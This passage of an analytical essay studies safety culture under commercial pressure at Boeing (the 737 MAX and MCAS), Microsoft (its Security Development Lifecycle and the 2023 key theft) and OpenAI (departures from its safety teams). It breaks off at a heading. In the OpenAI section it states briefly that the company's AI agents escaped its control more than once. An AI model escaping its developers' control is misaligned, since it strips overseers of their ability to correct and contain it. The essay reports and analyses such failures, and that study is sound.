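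*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and often argue like prosecutors, but they had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others, including e-mails that Boeing employees wrote years before the first crash.

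### From the merger to the MAX

Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997, and Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president. Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. In 2004 Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change the culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added that it was still a great engineering firm, but that people invest to make money. The economist William Lazonick later calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and paid $17.4 billion in dividends between 2013 and 2019.

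Those facts are on record, but it is an inference that they changed how engineers treated risk. The House committee called the shift "widely reported" and supported it with accounts from current and former employees, who remembered joining an engineer's paradise and watching schedules and costs gradually take priority. They may well be right, but people who contact investigators after two crashes are not a random sample, and nobody can now survey Boeing's engineers as they were in 1996.

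In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and that an all-new aircraft was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

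That December Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines that it would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a design objective. In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might jeopardize that objective.

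### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines farther forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust could push the nose up further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a turn the FAA requires for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly. Boeing considered adding small vanes to the wings, then settled on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down.

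In both crashes MCAS acted on a false reading:

1. A sensor on one side of the aircraft reported a dangerously high angle of attack when the real angle was safe.
2. The flight control computer relied on that sensor alone. The aircraft had a second one on the other side, but MCAS did not compare the two.
3. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface at the tail, and the nose went down.
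4. The pilots fought to bring the nose back up, the false reading continued, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610.
5. The aircraft entered a dive from which the pilots could not recover.

The Lion Air jet crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabilizer. On the Lion Air jet's previous flight, which had the same fault, an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to do this. The captain left the fix out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

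One faulty sensor could cause so much harm because Boeing counted on pilots as the backup. Aviation authorities grade failures by their consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and require designers to provide more protection against the worse ones. The grade for MCAS depended on how fast a pilot would react. Federal guidance assumes four seconds, but in a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing still assumed that pilots would cope, did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, and let it run on one sensor.

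Some of the discussion inside Boeing was about a different MCAS failure from the one that occurred in the two crashes. Notes from a May 2014 meeting list an MCAS failure as minor if the cockpit display announced it and major if it didn't. But the warning light that Boeing had considered would have shown that MCAS had failed to switch on, whereas in both crashes MCAS switched on when it shouldn't have.

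In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed, without analyzing what could happen if the new version failed. The chief project engineer approved the change. He later said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond to it. He had relied on the program's engineers, whom he did not supervise: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

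### Where the information stopped

Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees check designs on the agency's behalf. This spares the FAA from having to employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. Its authorized representatives, as it calls these employees, draw a Boeing salary while acting for the FAA. The House committee found that several of them knew about problems with the MAX:

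| Date | What people at Boeing knew or decided | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. At least four authorized representatives came to know this. | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots. No rule required it to. |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. | The FAA knew that MCAS existed but received the details piecemeal. |
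| December 2015 | An authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. | Nobody passed the question to the FAA. |
| March 2016 | Program leaders approved the more powerful version. | Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change. |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorized representative and an engineer raised false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted both concerns. | Nobody told the FAA. |
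| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAXs. An authorized representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020. | Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the Lion Air crash. |

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyer told the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly described it to regulators and airlines, by name and as a new system. An international team of aviation authorities partly agreed. It found that the FAA had heard of MCAS, but in fragments that went to disconnected groups, so FAA staff could not easily see what the whole system might do. Information about the foam strike got lost between units at NASA in much the same way. The team believed that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have demanded further analysis, which would have exposed the danger, though the team already knew about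 the crashes when it made this judgment.

Boeing surveyed more than 520 people in its ODA unit in November 2016, before the 737 MAX crashes, so hindsight could not have influenced their answers. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When members of Congress asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive replied that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be true, and a company that measured only whether staff knew the procedure would have thought it was doing very well. However, a single survey can't show whether the pressure had grown since the merger.

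The FAA was under pressure too. In February 2019 its specialists refused to let Boeing remove copper foil that protected the wings of its 787 airliner from lightning. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without it. The company appealed, and FAA managers overruled the specialists a week later. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's own aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

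Between the two crashes, FAA staff drafted a review of how the agency had certified MCAS and found no violations of its regulations. The broken sensor alert, however, departed from the design the FAA had approved. The House committee concluded that the rules were inadequate. Boeing could therefore comply with the certification rules and still produce a fatal design.

### The factory and the written safety system

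Production pressure also affected the factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, warned the head of the 737 program that exhausted employees and out-of-order work were endangering quality. He recommended stopping the line, as the military would. According to Pierson, the program head replied that the military is not a profit-making organization. That September about 50 unfinished 737s sat at the plant, and Boeing had brought back about 600 retired workers. Boeing did not slow production until April 2019, after the second crash, when it cut the rate from 52 aircraft a month to 42. There is no evidence that faulty assembly caused either crash, but the conditions Pierson described make assembly errors more likely.

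After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. By then Boeing had a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, collecting reports from staff and controlling risks. The system matched international and US frameworks on paper, but its procedures were complex and constantly changing, and they confused employees, especially across different sites. People at every level had trouble telling the company's safety measurements apart or saying what they were for.

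The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Some interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The company had reorganized its ODA unit to make interference harder, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible through salaries and how staff were ranked for furloughs. This looks like decoupling, although the panel described confusion more than pretense.

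Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off a 737-9 MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. During a repair at Boeing's factory, someone had removed the four bolts that secured the plug, and nobody had put them back. Even one bolt could have prevented the accident, Michigan Public (2025) reported, and investigators never established who reinstalled the plug.

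Boeing had a procedure for work on the door plug, which only certain technicians were supposed to do. None of them was working when somebody closed the plug, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Nobody properly documented the work either, so no quality inspection followed. The paperwork served a safety purpose, but the inspection depended on a record from the same people whose mistakes it was meant to catch.

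In June 2025 the NTSB gave the probable cause of the Alaska Airlines door plug accident as "Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight" to its factory workers. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report* lists inadequate FAA oversight and audits as contributing factors. CBS News quoted the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA.

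### Boeing by late 2026

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and promised in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) to track the completion of each one. But completing them all could still be box-ticking. The Senate Commerce Committee published a statement with a similar worry, asking for safety management systems that work in practice and not only in name.

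The FAA has leverage over production because Boeing needs its approval to build the MAX faster. In May 2026 the agency allowed an increase to 47 aircraft a month, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026), and by July the company was studying further increases. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that the chief executive's next target is 52 a month, the rate at which Boeing was building the MAX when the second one crashed. In November 2026 a new 737 assembly line passed an important regulatory step, but Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) noted in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could start deliveries and speed up production.

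Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that 737 MAX output was taking longer than expected to settle at 47 a month because wing production had lagged. The delay may show that Boeing has learned not to push unfinished aircraft down the line, as it did in 2018, or it may only reflect a shortage of wings.

None of this measures culture. In June 2025, Homendy said that Kelly Ortberg, who had become chief executive the previous summer, had made many safety improvements but needed to do more (OPB, 2025). Her opinion is informed, but Boeing could provide better evidence by asking its authorized representatives the 2016 questions again and publishing the answers. It would be a measured improvement if far fewer than 39% now perceived undue pressure and more felt safe reporting it.

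### Culture, incentives, delegation or error?

Commercial pressure is the best-documented explanation. The Southwest contract, the 2013 plan to play down MCAS and the rejected airspeed indicator all predate the crashes, and they show that Boeing was trying to avoid anything that might require simulator training. The share buybacks are weaker evidence. Lazonick's figures begin in 2013, after Boeing had decided to re-engine the 737, so this spending can't explain that decision. But it is hard to argue that Boeing couldn't afford more testing, because over those years shareholders received more than eight times the roughly $7 billion that Boeing saved by not designing a new aircraft.

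Culture matters here because incentives don't explain why nobody resisted them successfully. Boeing's engineers still noticed hazards. In 2015 and 2016 they asked almost exactly the right questions about MCAS, but colleagues and managers didn't respond adequately. So if the merger eroded anything, it was probably the engineers' influence more than their concern for safety. That would fit Stonecipher's stated aim, but the evidence for a decline since 1997 is still mostly testimony.

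Delegation helps explain why the warnings stayed inside Boeing. But the FAA might not have stopped the MAX even if its own staff had done all the checks, since its managers sided with Boeing in a dispute over the 787's lightning protection. The House committee favored a narrower remedy: requiring manufacturers to disclose results like those of the ten-second simulator test.

Catching this mistake would not have taken unusual foresight. Someone needed to repeat the failure analysis after the redesign, or tell the chief project engineer how MCAS worked before he approved it. Boeing's own requirements also said that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. Still, an older Boeing might have made the same mistake, because the four-second assumption came from federal guidance. Any large aircraft program also raises many concerns that prove unfounded, so investigators can always find a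 few that came true.

Problems with other Boeing aircraft make it less likely that the 737 MAX crashes resulted from an isolated engineering error. The FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery fires, and the NTSB found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that both its authorized representatives and the FAA had missed deficiencies. The door plug failed because workers had not reinstalled its bolts, a step that Boeing had understood for decades and that involved no new software or difficult prediction about pilots.

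## Did Microsoft make security durable by formalizing it?

Unlike Boeing, which already had a mature engineering process when it designed the 737 MAX, Microsoft built its formal security process in about three years, starting in 2002, and applied it across a very large company. The process probably made Microsoft's packaged software harder to attack. Yet in 2024 a US government board judged the company's security culture inadequate, after hackers had read American officials' e-mail. There is evidence for two possible explanations, that the culture had decayed and that the process had never properly covered the cloud services Microsoft now runs for its customers.

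Security differs from aircraft safety because attackers search for weaknesses and adapt to each new defense. But managers face a similar conflict, since engineers who spend a month looking for flaws can't spend it building features that customers will pay for.

### The memo and the halt

Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the change to a series of attacks that included the worms "I Love You", Code Red and Nimda, the last two in 2001. Worms are programs that spread from one computer to another. On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, e-mailed every full-time employee to say that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". He called the effort Trustworthy Computing. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) lists its four pillars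 as security, privacy, reliability and business practices.

There were reasons to doubt Gates. His example of good practice was a change to Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail program, that blocked viruses. The Register replied that the company had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, the analyst Michael Cherry (2002) counted Gates's initiative as Microsoft's third on security in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the company's top executive.

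Microsoft already had a group of security specialists, the Secure Windows Initiative, that trained developers and helped them review their code. Its leader, Steve Lipner, told DevX that by late 2001 his team could see this wasn't enough. The memo gave the specialists a claim on the developers' time. According to TechSpective's *The business world owes a lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014), Microsoft stopped work on Windows Server 2003, an operating system for business computers, gave nearly 10,000 developers intensive training, and reviewed the code. A New York Times report from the week of the memo, cited in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, gave a lower figure of 7,000 programmers, who were to stop development for February.

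### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft then turned this emergency work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner recalls that senior leaders approved it in about 2004. The process became mandatory for software that handles personal data, connects to a network or is meant for use in organizations, so little was exempt besides games for small children. In eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, Michael Howard, who helped design the process, said that it was "absolutely mandatory" and that the order came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer.

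Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, described what each product team had to do:

| Stage | Security work |
|---|---|
| **Training** | Everyone involved in developing software takes a security course each year, because most new graduates don't know how to avoid common flaws. |
| **Requirements** | The team gets a security adviser, sets its security goals and learns what it must achieve before release. |
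| **Design** | The team models threats and gives attackers fewer ways in, for instance by switching off features that most users don't need. |
| **Implementation** | Developers follow coding standards that favor safer ways of handling text and memory. They scan the code with automated tools, feed it malformed input ("fuzzing"), and review it by hand. |
| **Verification** | When the features are complete, the team holds a "security push" of further review and testing, which includes old code carried over from earlier versions. |
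| **Release** | The central security team carries out a Final Security Review. |
| **Response** | Staff investigate flaws that come to light after release, then change the tools, training or code reviews so that similar errors don't recur. |

The central team thought threat modeling was the most valuable part. For each component, developers listed what it had to protect and every interface through which someone could reach it. They then asked what an attacker could do, estimated how likely that was, and chose a countermeasure. Developers used the results to see which code needed the most care, and testers used them to decide where to concentrate. Lipner and Howard thought less of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a nearly finished product. They argued that if the specialists found many flaws, an earlier stage had failed and the team should go back to it.

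The Final Security Review took place two to six months before the software was complete. The product team filled in a questionnaire and sat for an interview. Reviewers checked whether the product could withstand attacks that had worked on similar software. They also rechecked bugs that had first looked like security problems but were later judged harmless.

No product under the mandate could ship without this review, but Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". It gave the product team and top management an assessment of how well the software would resist attack, so the decision to delay a launch presumably stayed with executives. The first review did lead to significant changes in the settings Windows Server 2003 shipped with.

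The adviser, whom staff called a "security buddy", came from the central team and stayed with a product from its first plans to its release. Advisers reviewed plans, answered questions and warned managers if security work was falling behind. Microsoft kept the central team small so that product teams would stay responsible for fixing their own problems. The process resembles what Adler and Borys call enabling formalization, because it came with tools, explanations and someone to ask.

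When Microsoft extended the lifecycle beyond Windows, other teams often complained that it was too Windows-centric, Howard recalled in Microsoft's anniversary account, and the company had to let the requirements vary. The first products to go through the whole process did not appear until November 2005, according to Microsoft, nearly four years after Gates's memo.

### Did it reduce vulnerabilities?

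Lipner and Howard measured the results by counting security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issued when it fixed flaws in released software. Windows Server 2003, the first operating system made with most of the lifecycle, had fewer serious bulletins in its first year than its predecessor, Windows 2000, had in its own. Bulletins for SQL Server and Exchange also fell after their teams held security pushes. The most striking result was for the new version of Microsoft's web server, which had one bulletin in two years, about a component that was off by default. Code Red had spread through earlier versions.

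These counts are weak evidence. Microsoft did the counting, decided what deserved a bulletin, and rated the older Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively, because it had no formal severity scale when that system came out. One bulletin can cover several flaws. The counts also include only flaws that somebody found, so they depend on how many people were looking and how hard.

For SQL Server and Exchange, Lipner and Howard compared equal periods before and after an update to the same product. Researchers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so they might have found fewer in the later period anyway. The Windows comparison avoids this problem because it covers the first year of each system. After the worms of 2001, more people were probably looking for flaws in the newer system too. The Windows comparison is therefore some evidence that the lifecycle worked. Lipner and Howard called their results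 encouraging but said it was too early for conclusive claims.

Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned within days of the memo that progress toward trustworthy software would be harder to measure than performance or features. Measuring that progress became harder still when Microsoft moved its business to the cloud, where customers use software on Microsoft's computers instead of installing it on their own. Cloud companies don't always disclose a flaw if they can fix it without customers having to act. A low count of published flaws is therefore even weaker evidence of security for a cloud service than for installed software.

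### An unheeded warning and a stolen key

In 2017 a Microsoft engineer warned the company about a weakness that could let hackers into customers' cloud services. Dudley and Burke (2024) reported his account in *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw*. He said colleagues agreed it was a huge issue but "violently disagreed with me that we should move quickly to fix it", and that the company feared losing government business. Russian hackers later used the weakness against several US agencies, including the one responsible for nuclear weapons. The engineer's account is mainly one former employee's explanation of other people's motives. If he is right, managers faced the choice described in Gates's memo and did the opposite of what it called for.

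The best-documented failure came in May 2023. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Anyone with the key can forge tokens. A group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen key to break into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

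The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructed what went wrong. The board was a panel of government and private-sector members that investigated major cyberattacks. The failures it found differ in whether a process for developing software could have prevented them:

| What went wrong | Could the lifecycle have caught it? |
|---|---|
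| In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual way it replaced them. | Probably not. Staff made this decision about a service that was already running. |
| Nothing alerted staff that a key from 2016, due for retirement in March 2021, still worked. | Perhaps, but Microsoft had designed this system more than 20 years earlier, probably before the lifecycle existed. |
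| Microsoft published consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the code that told them apart. A consumer key could then open government mailboxes. | Yes, in principle. Threat modeling should catch this kind of design change. |
| Microsoft bought a company in 2020 and gave one of its engineers access to the corporate network, although hackers had already compromised the engineer's device. | No. The lifecycle dealt with products, not acquisitions. |
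| Microsoft lacked the logs to find out how or when the hackers took the key. | Probably not. It depended on which records the company kept while running the service. |

Microsoft thinks the hackers who got in through the acquired company's engineer in 2021 probably also obtained the key, but it gave the board no specific evidence. If Microsoft is right, growth weakened its security by bringing a compromised computer onto its network.

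The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written their own alert, which relied on a log available only to customers who paid Microsoft for a premium license. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably been stolen from a file saved during a system crash. It soon realized it had found no such file, and admitted this to the board in November. It did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

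### The board's verdict on culture

The Department of Homeland Security published the report on April 2, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul", and that the company had drifted from the ethos of Gates's memo.

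The board's comparison of Microsoft with other cloud companies is the strongest part of its case. In 2009 hackers attacked Google and many other companies, and investigators later linked the campaign to the same group. Google then rebuilt its identity system so that, as far as possible, it recorded every pass it issued and could reject any it hadn't. Amazon and Oracle had other designs that limited what a thief could do. At least one major provider was already using each safeguard the board recommended, so the recommendations didn't depend on hindsight. However, the board learned about these designs in briefings from Microsoft's competitors, who had an interest in the comparison.

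The board inferred the state of Microsoft's culture from the company's decisions and errors. None of the board's seven stated reasons rests on a survey of staff. One of them, the importance of Microsoft's products, explains why the company should meet a high standard but doesn't show that it failed to. The board accepted that any single failing might be understandable and based its conclusion on the pattern of failings.

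One detail supports its reading. Microsoft had automated key replacement in its system for business customers and intended to do the same for consumers, but never finished. The company met a higher standard in one part of its work than in another, as the US Navy did when it built Thresher. The staff who stopped replacing keys wanted to avoid outages, and they may even have felt loyal to Trustworthy Computing, since reliability was one of its four pillars.

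### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and it expanded the program after the board's report. Its security chief, Charlie Bell, promised to put security above all other features. SecurityWeek reported that he also planned to place deputy chief information security officers in each product team and link part of senior leaders' pay to security. According to Computer Weekly's coverage of the first progress report, Microsoft also added a governance council and weekly reviews by top management, and made security part of every employee's performance review. The deputy officers have a similar role to the old security buddies but are more senior.

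Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the program's effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That figure doesn't show how much of the work Microsoft would have done anyway. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentary, rejected the claim that this was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, pointing out that Microsoft had not halted development of its core software as it had in 2002. The Cyber Safety Review Board had urged the company to consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements.

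Microsoft said in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that three objectives had reached their targets, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Campus Technology had counted 28 objectives in *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). If the total is still 28, ten objectives fall into none of those groups.

Some of the reported results are real changes to Microsoft's systems. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company retired 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, which leaves attackers with fewer ways in. It also says that foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited", a lesson that fits the forgotten key of 2016. It reports that more than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training. Like the near-perfect checklist figures from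 Ontario's hospitals, this measures completion and is weak evidence of what people do afterward.

Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) records a nine-point rise since February 2024 in engineers' sentiment about security, a measure of safety climate. The rise is encouraging, but by then employees knew that security counted in their performance reviews, which gave them a reason to answer favorably. In September 2026, company leaders told Geller that their effort to change the culture was working (*Accountability, oversight and AI*, 2026).

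Serious incidents continued. In 2025 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into at least 60 organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to Outlook Business' *Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Vulnerability to Breach 60+ Organisations*. The US nuclear weapons agency was again among the victims. The attacks affected only copies of SharePoint that customers ran on their own servers.

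The next year Microsoft tested its code with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. ProPublica reported from internal records that in April 2026 alone the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, faster than engineers could fix them. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft expected the more serious flaws to take months to fix and put off the rest indefinitely.

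In November 2026 Microsoft confirmed that hackers had obtained administrators' e-mail addresses and other account details through Entra Connect Health, a service for monitoring identity systems. *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026) noted that the stolen details could help criminals write convincing phishing messages. The damage was far smaller than in 2023, and Microsoft found the flaw itself. But *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company had introduced the flaw on July 23, less than two weeks after publishing its latest progress report. Microsoft didn't find it until November 9 and took another ten days to deploy a fix. Because the flaw was new, Microsoft can't attribute it to code from before the initiative.

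### Success, decay or a poor fit?

The lifecycle, as a formal process, outlasted the emergency that produced it and the tenures of the two executives who made it mandatory. It was still in use, much revised, about 20 years later. The professionalization view predicts this durability, and the early bulletin counts suggest that the process did some good while its founders were running it.

The lifecycle's poor fit with cloud services explains much of the 2023 intrusion. It tied most security work to a release, when a team could review a finished product and then move on to the next version. A signing key has no releases to prompt a review, and it becomes a greater risk each year that nobody replaces it.

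But fit can't be the whole explanation. The SharePoint that hackers attacked in 2025 is software that customers install themselves, which is what Lipner and Howard designed the lifecycle for. The 231 serious flaws found in April 2026 are harder to interpret without the same test on a competitor's product of similar size and age. Google also ran cloud services, and it changed its identity system after the 2009 attack. The lifecycle had a response stage meant to help Microsoft learn from attacks. If managers had still given security the priority that Gates demanded, they would probably have noticed that the process no longer fit the business. Their failure to notice looks like decay, even if product teams were completing every step that applied to them.

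The case provides little evidence about the effect of headcount, because Microsoft was already a huge company in 2002. There is better evidence for an effect of production pressure, in the engineer's account of 2017 and the unfinished work on key replacement.

Microsoft again faces the choice in Gates's memo with its SharePoint backlog. It can move engineers from new features to repairs, as it did in 2002, or leave known flaws in place for longer. Its progress reports include the number of engineers assigned to security, but delaying a product to fix those flaws would be better evidence that someone has the authority to stop a release.

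## What happened to safety at OpenAI as it became a product company?

OpenAI is a closer test of what growth does to safety than Microsoft, because OpenAI was small when it started to formalize its safety work. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and wrote most of its formal safety process after ChatGPT gave it a mass-market product in late 2022.

By late 2026 OpenAI had more formal process than ever and had cancelled a nearly finished model on safety grounds. It had also broken up or reorganized several safety teams, and its AI agents had escaped its control more than once. The dilution and professionalization views each explain part of this record. A third explanation, that OpenAI kept fixing problems after launch while its models became much more dangerous, fits at least as well.

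### Launches and new hires

| Period | Products and business | Safety process added | Teams and people lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | GPT-4 and a paid version of ChatGPT | A Superalignment team with a promised 20% of computing power, a Preparedness team and a Preparedness Framework | Superalignment's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. It later disbanded its AGI readiness team. |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | A second version of the Preparedness Framework | The head of the Preparedness team stepped down. |
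| July–August 2026 | Reported preparations for a stock-market listing | One vice-president for research and safety, and a pause in training | The head of safety systems left. The Financial Times reported the end of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. |
| September–October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | A well-known safety researcher on the board's safety committee, draft rules for training, and a cancelled launch | OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The lead author of its safety reports resigned. |

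That author, David Robinson, incidentally hinted at how fast the staff had grown. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". If he meant the longest-serving 5%, and a tenth of the staff leave each year, the tenure formula implies that OpenAI's headcount slightly more than doubled every year. If more people leave, slower growth gives the same result.

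OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Robinson oversaw 12 of them, an average of one every three and a half months. By September 2026 the pace was much faster. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company launched GPT-6 Astra early that month, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and planned another model for October. Testing can be just as thorough on a faster schedule, because related models can share tests and software can run many of them, but people still have to read and debate the results.

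Advertising added a new form of commercial pressure. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the research scientist Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT and compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. She was concerned about what the company might do with the things users had confided in ChatGPT. That concern is separate from catastrophic risk, but her resignation does show that a source of income changed what some employees thought the company was for.

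### A fifth of the computing power

In 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than current ones. OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team, which Lawfare calls a nontrivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power.

Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power for its research. He also complained that safety culture had lost out to products over several years (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

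Leike is a former manager complaining about his own budget, and heads of research teams rarely think they have enough. But the resource he said was short was the one OpenAI had promised. The team's end is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on his word. The team lasted only as long as its two sponsors stayed at the company. Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously goes further than the evidence, since the company kept other safety teams, including Preparedness.

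More people left that year. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that resignations, including that of cofounder John Schulman, had decimated the group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In October Miles Brundage left, and Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the AGI readiness team he led. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the team's job as thinking about policies to help the company and society prepare. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish.

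The departures are weaker evidence of a decline in safety than they seem, because good AI researchers can easily find other work and some of those who left wanted to start companies. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems until 2024, left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. Still, when several of a company's most senior safety people leave within a few months, newcomers can no longer learn from them, whatever their reasons for going.

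### Who looks after the Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sets out how the company tracks, forecasts and protects against catastrophic risks from its frontier models. A Preparedness team did this work. The first version covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI published a second version in 2025.

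The framework has outlasted several of the people responsible for it. Aleksander Mądry led the team until OpenAI reassigned him. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan running it day to day, and then he stepped down too. On the professionalization view, this is good news because the duties passed from one holder to the next, but a post can survive while losing its influence. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee said Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with real power. This is one anonymous opinion and hard to check from outside, though someone inside OpenAI could compare how often each leader's objections changed a launch.

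### Safety moves under research

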